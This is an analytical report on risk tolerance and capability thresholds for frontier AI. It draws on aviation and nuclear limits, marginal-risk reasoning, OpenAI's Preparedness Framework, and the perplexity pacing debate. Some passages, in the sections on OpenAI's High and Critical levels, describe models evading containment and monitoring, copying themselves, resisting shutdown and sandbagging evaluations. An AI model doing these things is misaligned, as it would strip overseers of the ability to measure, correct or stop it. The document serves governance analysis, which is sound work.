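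The developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can easily check this in advance, but the threshold is a poor guide to which models are the most dangerous. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, the chairs who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

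Under the Code, developers also estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. Unlike most risk scores, such a forecast can turn out to be plainly wrong. If a company expects to reach the next tier in two years and gets there in six months, it has good reason to distrust its other forecasts.

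Caputo and colleagues would allow for errors with a *safety buffer*, a margin that keeps a borderline model out of too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurements are less certain and where the tier is higher. By that logic, a forecast before training needs a larger buffer than a test of the finished model. A large buffer will put some harmless models in a high tier. That is a minor problem if the early tier only requires better security and more frequent tests, but a serious one if the tier stops the training run.

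A model can also pose risks inside the company before its release. Someone could steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, during training. Employees could misuse it, or give it access to the company's systems to help with their work. Delaying the release doesn't remove these risks, so a developer may have to pause work on the model itself, as OpenAI did with Astra in 2026.

The three schemes handle this period differently. NVIDIA, which stated in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, plans to restrict access to a model's weights once the model shows frontier capabilities. By then someone may already have copied the weights. Caputo and colleagues would have developers protect the weights from the start of development, based only on the forecast. This seems clearly better, because a developer can relax security later but can't get stolen weights back.

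The Code requires security throughout a model's life and lighter tests at *trigger points*, which the developer can define by date, computing power, stage of development or who has access. But the only fixed deadline for the first full assessment is when the model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months with only the lighter tests, unless the results called for more. It could close this gap by completing the full assessment before its own staff start using the model.

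## How an organisation sets the risk it will tolerate

Whether a project is halted depends on the limit, however often the team rescores the system. The triage hospital's board set its limit of 8 by judgement alone. Older industries have had decades to explain their limits, and aviation and nuclear power regulators have published their reasoning.

### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known aviation limit applies to each *catastrophic failure condition*, meaning a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells manufacturers that the average probability of each such condition should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower.

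The figure of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour. They estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they allowed such faults a combined probability of one in ten million. Adding up every possible failure to check this total proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

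So the limit is based on a rough accident rate and a guess about the number of ways a plane can fail, not on how many deaths passengers would accept in return for faster travel. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft built under its rules have proved acceptably safe in service, and it warns that the limit is not a target for the accident rate.

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause about nine catastrophes. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a calculated one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. An AI developer that copied only the numerical limit would leave out much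 of what makes planes safe.

### The British nuclear bands

Britain's best-known nuclear limits protect individuals. In 1986, after a public inquiry into a proposed power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) was the result. The revised edition of 1992 uses four levels:

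| Chance of death per year | What the level means | HSE's justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should bear | About the highest risk that large groups of workers accept in any British industry |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A later inquiry proposed it, and HSE judged it broadly achievable and measurable |
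| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Similar to the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

These justifications mostly start from risks that people already run. That is reasonable, but people may run a risk without agreeing to it, as when a miner has no other job to go to. HSE recognises that people demand much lower risks when someone else imposes them, so it sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers, but it gives no calculation for making that limit ten times stricter.

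Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the operator must make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE calls a risk in this band "tolerable" but not "acceptable". People put up with it for some benefit, and they expect somebody to keep trying to reduce it.

Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant that gives each of them a 1 in 20,000 chance of death per year. A new safety system would lower this to 1 in 50,000 and so prevent about six deaths over 20 years. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £12 million. If the system costs £15 million, its cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the operator has to install it. The operator could refuse if the system cost £500 million.

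Prices in between are harder to judge, and HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance. The key case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report criticism that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. HSE sees the flexibility as an advantage, writing in its *ALARP "at a glance"* that flexibility lets regulators set goals instead of prescribing methods.

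The hospital's limit of 8 has no middle band. Once both hazards scored 8 or less, the team could stop work on safety, even if a cheap change would have made patients safer still. Adding a second, lower limit would fix this.

### Two meanings of "proportional"

Organisations often promise that their approach to risk will be "proportional", which can mean two quite different things.

One approach is to require more safeguards for riskier systems, as in Canada's four levels and the risk tiers that Caputo and colleagues propose. This sets how much effort a team should make, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

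The other meaning is that the limit on each use tightens as deployment grows. Suppose an organisation tolerates an average of at most one severe harm a year from a system. If people use the system *N* times a year, each use can have at most a 1/*N* chance of causing severe harm:

| Uses per year | Highest permitted rate | Severe harms per year if the rate stays at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
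| 1 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 100,000 |

A pilot that only just meets the limit would therefore exceed it 100,000-fold after growing to a billion uses. Even a system at exactly the permitted rate has about a 26% chance of causing two or more severe harms in a given year, if the harms are independent. An organisation that wants to be 95% sure of a year without severe harms needs a rate about 20 times lower.

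The testing rule described earlier requires about three billion trials without a failure to show that a rate is below one in a billion. Releasing the system gradually doesn't solve the problem, because after a million harmless uses the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million, which would permit only 330,000 uses a year. A team that relied on counting alone could therefore never justify growth. It also needs evidence about how the harm would come about and what would prevent it, much as aircraft engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts instead of counting crashes.

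### Each person's risk and the total

A limit on each person's risk doesn't change with the number of users. If the limit is one in a million per year and each person uses the system 100 times a year, the permitted risk per use is about one in 100 million, whether the system has a thousand users or a billion.

An activity can fail a limit on total harm but meet a limit on each person's risk, or the reverse. When HSE wrote its nuclear guidance, British traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year, over 5,000 times a limit of one death a year. But the average person's annual risk was about 1 in 10,000, roughly the most HSE would let an industrial plant impose on anyone. The remote clinic's triage model just meets a limit of one severe harm a year, but each patient's 2% risk would exceed even a limit of 1 in 100 per person.

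For ordinary products, the limit on each person's risk should take priority over the limit on total risk. It protects small groups, and it doesn't penalise a useful system just because many people benefit from it. The limit on total risk still helps show where a small improvement would save many lives.

The limit on each person's risk is not enough when a single event could kill everyone. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everybody on Earth, each person's risk would be at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but hardly anyone would accept the system. HSE writes that the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total risk, and it considers large accidents separately as *societal risk*.

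To judge how much risk of a major disaster society would tolerate, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked at disasters the country was already guarding against. Safety improvements at the industrial installations on Canvey Island, by the Thames, had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 per year was perhaps the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they have some choice about running it, as with nuclear power.

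Some regulators are much stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues describe permits a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the permitted probability a hundredfold. Across industries and countries, the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. An AI company that says it follows the practice of other industries could therefore choose from limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

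A limit on total harm also needs someone to add up the harm from every source. If five companies each sell a model that kills one person a year, each company meets a limit of one death a year, but the public suffers five. HSE faced this problem with reactors. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had settled for a limit on each plant, partly because competing companies would propose plants one at a time.

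Within a single system, the same problem is how to divide the total tolerated risk among its sources. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for AI, which would limit how much each component of a system may add to the expected harm. As with Concorde's 100 failure conditions, the shares add up to the intended total only if the list of components is complete.

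### Three choices behind a limit

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mostly set risk limits by studying the risks people already accept or by copying limits from elsewhere. Few have systematically compared costs and benefits. AI may need such a comparison because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

An organisation can set the risk it will tolerate by weighing harm against benefit. Shipping regulators did this with a ratio of deaths to benefit taken from aviation, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue is a poor measure for AI because a model that contributes to a scientific discovery may earn its developer very little, while one that keeps people gambling may earn a lot. The people who benefit may also not be those at risk. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby and mostly benefits people further away.

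Koessler and colleagues also argue that an organisation should count benefits when it defines its limit. Guidance to ignore benefits once a risk exceeds the limit concerns the later step of applying it. If benefits counted again at that step, a company could argue that its most profitable systems should be allowed to exceed any limit.

If expensive safeguards justify a looser limit, the hazards that are hardest to fix get the most lenient treatment. The two nuclear limits avoid this because expense affects what an operator has to do about a risk between them, but can't make a risk above the upper limit tolerable. An AI company would weigh delay as well as expense. Six more months of testing might be grossly disproportionate for a small risk between the limits, but the company would have to wait if the risk were above the upper limit.

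**Uncertainty.** An organisation also has to decide whether it would rather risk stopping a safe system or releasing a dangerous one. Suppose a team's best estimate of the chance of a fatal failure is 1 in 20,000 per year, but the true figure could plausibly be 1 in 2,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the system passes on the best estimate but fails on the pessimistic one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where harm is more serious and harder to reverse. By that reasoning, a team could use its best estimate for a spam filter and the pessimistic one for a model that might help spread a disease. It should choose before seeing the results, so that the choice doesn't depend on which estimate would let the project continue.

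In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and nobody can quantify the harms. One alternative is robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures. A developer using it might choose a slower release with tolerable results in nearly all of those futures over a faster one with better results on average. Ziosi and colleagues note that such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

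### Who should set the limit

Companies know most about their own systems, and they can revise a risk limit faster than a legislature can. But they profit from releasing a system while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators therefore have more legitimacy and better incentives, and that companies should set limits only if regulators don't.

Other dangerous industries mostly follow this advice. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies must prove they meet the standard. AI companies mostly govern themselves, and government oversight of them relies largely on voluntary commitments.

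*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of frontier developers, and almost all of them scored below 10% on defining a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No developer expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, so none had stated the highest probability of disaster it would accept.

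Regulators might not agree on a number either. Behrens and Özcan report that US nuclear operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. AI regulators would also need information that is now split up. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

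HSE wrote that Parliament and the public, rather than experts or regulators, should have the final say on whether the benefits of nuclear power outweigh its risks, because the people who bear a risk should help decide whether it is tolerable. Some experts objected that the public couldn't understand the figures. People's fears also don't follow death counts closely. HSE mentions the suggestion that people tolerate the idea of electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year, more readily than the idea of poisoning. But a person can understand the numbers and still dread one kind of death more than another, so fears that don't match death counts are a weak reason to exclude the public.

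Consulting the public is practical within limits. When HSE extended its nuclear approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, it received more than 150 responses to its draft, many of them joint replies from several interested parties. The responses were a useful check on HSE's reasoning, but they were not a vote. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels drawn from different affected groups. A national panel would still leave out most of the people at risk, because a model released in one country can do harm in any other.

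Who decides how much risk is tolerable should depend on who could be hurt. A hospital board can reasonably set limits for its own patients, within the law and with patients taking part in the decision. A frontier developer has a much weaker claim to decide how much risk of a pandemic is tolerable for people who have never used its product.

### Risk relative to competitors

All the limits so far apply to the risk a system carries. An organisation can instead limit *marginal risk*, which is how much risk the system adds compared with some baseline without it.

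For ordinary AI products, the obvious baseline is whatever the system replaces. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the existing process when nobody can establish the right answer in every case, for instance because outcomes take years to appear. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

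Some frontier developers use a different baseline, their competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company policies that permit weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones. The argument is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use the competitor's model instead, and that they may drive customers to the less careful company. GovAI also notes that marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, is generally easier to measure than total risk, so a company may be able to apply a limit on it sooner.

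A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor's model can already do the same things. This argument is most convincing when the competitor's model is available for download, because nobody can withdraw it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a new downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only copies cheap and accessible capabilities. It also warns that a comparison at release is not enough, because users may later modify the model and weaken its protections.

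But a new AI model joins its competitors on the market, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one, so small increases in risk can accumulate. If a rule allows each release to carry 10% more risk than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 without any company breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially.

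Marginal risk can also look small when the total risk is very high. The forum discussion *marginal risk is bs* includes a thought experiment about three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer withdrew, it would still be 96%, so each company could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will.

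A company should at least state the baseline it uses to measure a new model's added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A world without modern AI is the better baseline for a limit, because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a riskier model. The limit should also be an absolute amount of risk rather than a percentage increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Koessler and colleagues recommend an absolute limit, as does *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's early safety policy by the policy institute IAPS.

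A competitor's release is a bad reason to raise the risk limit, because the public doesn't become more willing to accept a disaster when a second company makes one more likely. The release can still be a good reason to reconsider a particular safeguard that no longer protects anyone.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed numerical limits for AI risk. xAI's policy, for example, refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. These figures cover only severity, so they leave open whether a 1% chance of such an attack would be too high, or a one-in-a-million chance.

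In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year. He argues that the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he gives a figure closer to one in 100 million per year.

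The derivation is loose. Russell's starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the US limit on core damage and 100 times stricter than the French one, but treating extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown is very lenient. Extending the Dutch rule to eight billion deaths would give a permitted probability of about one in 60 billion trillion per year, which no evidence could establish.

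The exact limit may not matter much at present, because estimates of the risk are so far above it. The same interview quotes the heads of Google and Anthropic as putting the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 10% and 25%. These are personal guesses, and catastrophic harm need not mean extinction. But even 10% spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 100,000 times Russell's looser limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares a one-in-ten risk to a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft may end in catastrophe, though passengers could choose not to board those aircraft.

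Others have asked companies to estimate the risk before setting a limit. The physicist Arthur Compton said he approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 news report, describes a paper in which Max Tegmark and three students at MIT urge AI companies to calculate the equivalent probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. Compton could use known physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave, so a company's answer would depend heavily on who made the estimate.

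Koessler and colleagues propose that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they leave both numbers blank. Because current estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend that companies use such limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, which developers can test more directly.

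## Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers of frontier models mostly base their limits on what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a specified ability that triggers a predefined response once a model has it or may have it. One example is the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help.

Such an ability is much easier to test than a risk. Researchers can build a practice network, let the model attack it and see how far it gets. To estimate how much damage criminals would do with the model in a year, they would also need figures such as the number of attackers and the cost of each attack. Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed widely on these figures.

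The test is easier because it leaves all of that out. Its result is the same whether only ten researchers will have access to the model or anyone can download it. Somebody still has to judge how dangerous each ability is and how to respond to it.

### Compute, capability and risk

Developers and regulators also use thresholds based on training compute and thresholds based on risk itself. The three measure different things, and a developer can know them at different times:

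| Threshold | What it measures | When a developer can know it | What it is fit to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | Before training starts | Closer testing, reporting, better security |
| Capability | What the model can do, or help someone do | Once there is a model to test | Particular safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm, with safeguards in place | After estimating who will use the model, how, and how well the safeguards work | A decision on whether the remaining risk is tolerable |

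Compute is easy to count and hard for a company to dispute, but the same amount of it produces a more capable model every year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each in training, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of that year's Claude models. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ may catch more, but it also catches many unremarkable models.

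Developers can also improve a model without a bigger training run, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift undermines rules that use the scale of pretraining to decide which models to monitor. High training compute is therefore a good reason to test a model but a poor reason to halt its development, and low compute doesn't show that a model is harmless.

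It makes sense to base thresholds on risk, but risk estimates are too unreliable to decide individual cases. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a company will tolerate at most a 1% chance per year that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills thousands. Its experts judge that an unprotected model able to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon would exceed that limit. The company makes this ability its threshold and tests each new model for it instead of repeating the full risk estimate. If the experts were wrong, the threshold is in the wrong place, and testing the model won't reveal the mistake.

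### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version is dated 15 April 2025, is a full example of this approach. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations, and wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

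The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds in three areas, called Tracked Categories. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A *Critical* capability brings a meaningful risk of a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

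| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat without people when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
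| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

The fixed starting dates are a strength, since a competitor's release can't shift a baseline set in 2021.

The wording is still imprecise. Suppose that in a safe stand-in for weapons work, 10% of beginners succeed with the tools of 2021 and 14% succeed with the model's help. One assessor could call that increase meaningful and another could call it trivial, because the threshold doesn't specify how large the increase must be. Assessors could also disagree about which targets are "reasonably" well defended and how many critical systems count as "many".

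OpenAI won't release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The requirements differ because the harm could start in different places. Most of the danger from a High model comes from outsiders, who can't use it until OpenAI releases it or somebody steals it. OpenAI therefore requires strong security while it develops a High model, and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model might do severe harm from inside the company. One that can break into almost any computer system could break into OpenAI's own, including the systems meant to contain and monitor it. One that automates AI research could produce stronger successors faster than OpenAI's staff can examine them.

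This reasoning already applies to some models rated High, and OpenAI partly recognises that. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It warns that a model able to get around its containment or monitoring, and to act for long periods without direction, could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has described adequate safeguards, even if nobody has built them. The general rule that Critical models need safeguards during development should prevent that reading, but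 the table would be clearer if it also required working safeguards.

OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement shows how hard it is to choose a test that gives enough warning. OpenAI accepts either of two signs. The first is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The second, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is several months in which each generation of progress, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models before confirming the second sign.

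A company that waited for proof could therefore act far too late. OpenAI has acted without proof. In August 2026, for example, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra.

These thresholds also cover only dangers that somebody knows how to test for. To become a Tracked Category, a capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that don't meet all the criteria may become Research Categories, which have no High or Critical levels. The Research Categories include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to *sandbag* (perform differently in tests than in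 real use).

Sandbagging matters for every other threshold, because a model that hides an ability will seem to be below the limit. OpenAI's answer is either to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The second option is sensible, but a sufficiently cautious bound may put the model over a threshold it hasn't reached.

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 version is clearer than the previous one and much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. It mainly objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which could describe a filter that stops nine in ten dangerous requests or one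 that stops all but one in a million. It is less fair to the instruction to halt at Critical, which is quite definite once OpenAI accepts that a model has reached that level.

### When the safeguards are not ready

A threshold's value depends on what the company has promised to do when a model reaches it, and that promise matters most when the model's safeguards aren't ready. Two companies could test for the same ability and still behave very differently if one has promised to halt and the other has promised only that it "may consider" a pause. The second company's managers could consider a pause, decide against it and continue the work without breaking their promise.

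Most developers' promises are closer to the second kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies. It found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. The frameworks often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

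The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under their standard, a company first states how much risk it will accept. It then pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards and commits to pausing if the safeguards fall short.

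A hypothetical company might promise that if beginners succeed at a proxy task for weapons work 20% more often with its model than without it, its filters will block at least 99.9% of dangerous requests before release. If the filters blocked only 99%, the company would have to delay the release. An outsider with the test results could check whether the company had kept that promise.

None of the twelve frameworks came close to that standard. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Scores for defining a risk tolerance were all below 25%, and the thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified, which is a serious gap in a method that only tests for abilities on a list.

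Companies could write better frameworks without any new science. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the best practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic described anything like a chief risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis and evaluation, the best practices together reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need to be developed.

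They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments, or made them less specific, without clearly explaining why. If a company keeps no record of what it changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but made long-range autonomy and self-replication Research Categories, explaining that its analysis of how they could lead to harm was not mature enough. That may well be true, but the change also means that a model can get better at copying itself without reaching any threshold that requires OpenAI to halt.

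The exact percentages deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that keeping some discretion may be pragmatic when so much is uncertain. Their standard comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders. Other graders might weight the criteria differently and get a different ranking.

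The finding about wording is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the documents. Companies may also have more reason to write vaguely, because California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a company that promises little runs less risk of a fine. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

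Each company writes its own capability thresholds and runs its own tests, so their limits are hard to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure they could all use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens, the average loss is

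*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is e^*L*. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. It did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower figure means better prediction.

Researchers measure *L* after pretraining, so it is also known as pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. On that view, a company that tracks how well a model predicts is tracking the source of all its separate abilities.

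On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and that a lab show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

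In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their essay, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism was true of the proposal as it stood, but a shared measure would make it easier to agree on a limit later.

OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Caputo's 2025 observation that progress in pretraining might be stalling therefore looks out of date. The faster pace also matters when choosing a limit, because labs that agreed to stop at a loss 0.05 below the current best would have only about four months to prepare,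 compared with more than two years at the old pace.

The proposal fits the earlier years less well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and teaching models to reason. A limit set in 2023 a little beyond GPT-4's score might have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, while allowing almost everything else OpenAI achieved up to late 2025.

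This is also the first of three objections that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised in his 4 December reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and learn from rewards.

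*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a news report, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities don't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would then make the model's perplexity infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily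 spot that trick. They would have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model on something other than predicting the next token, because it might have honest reasons for either change.

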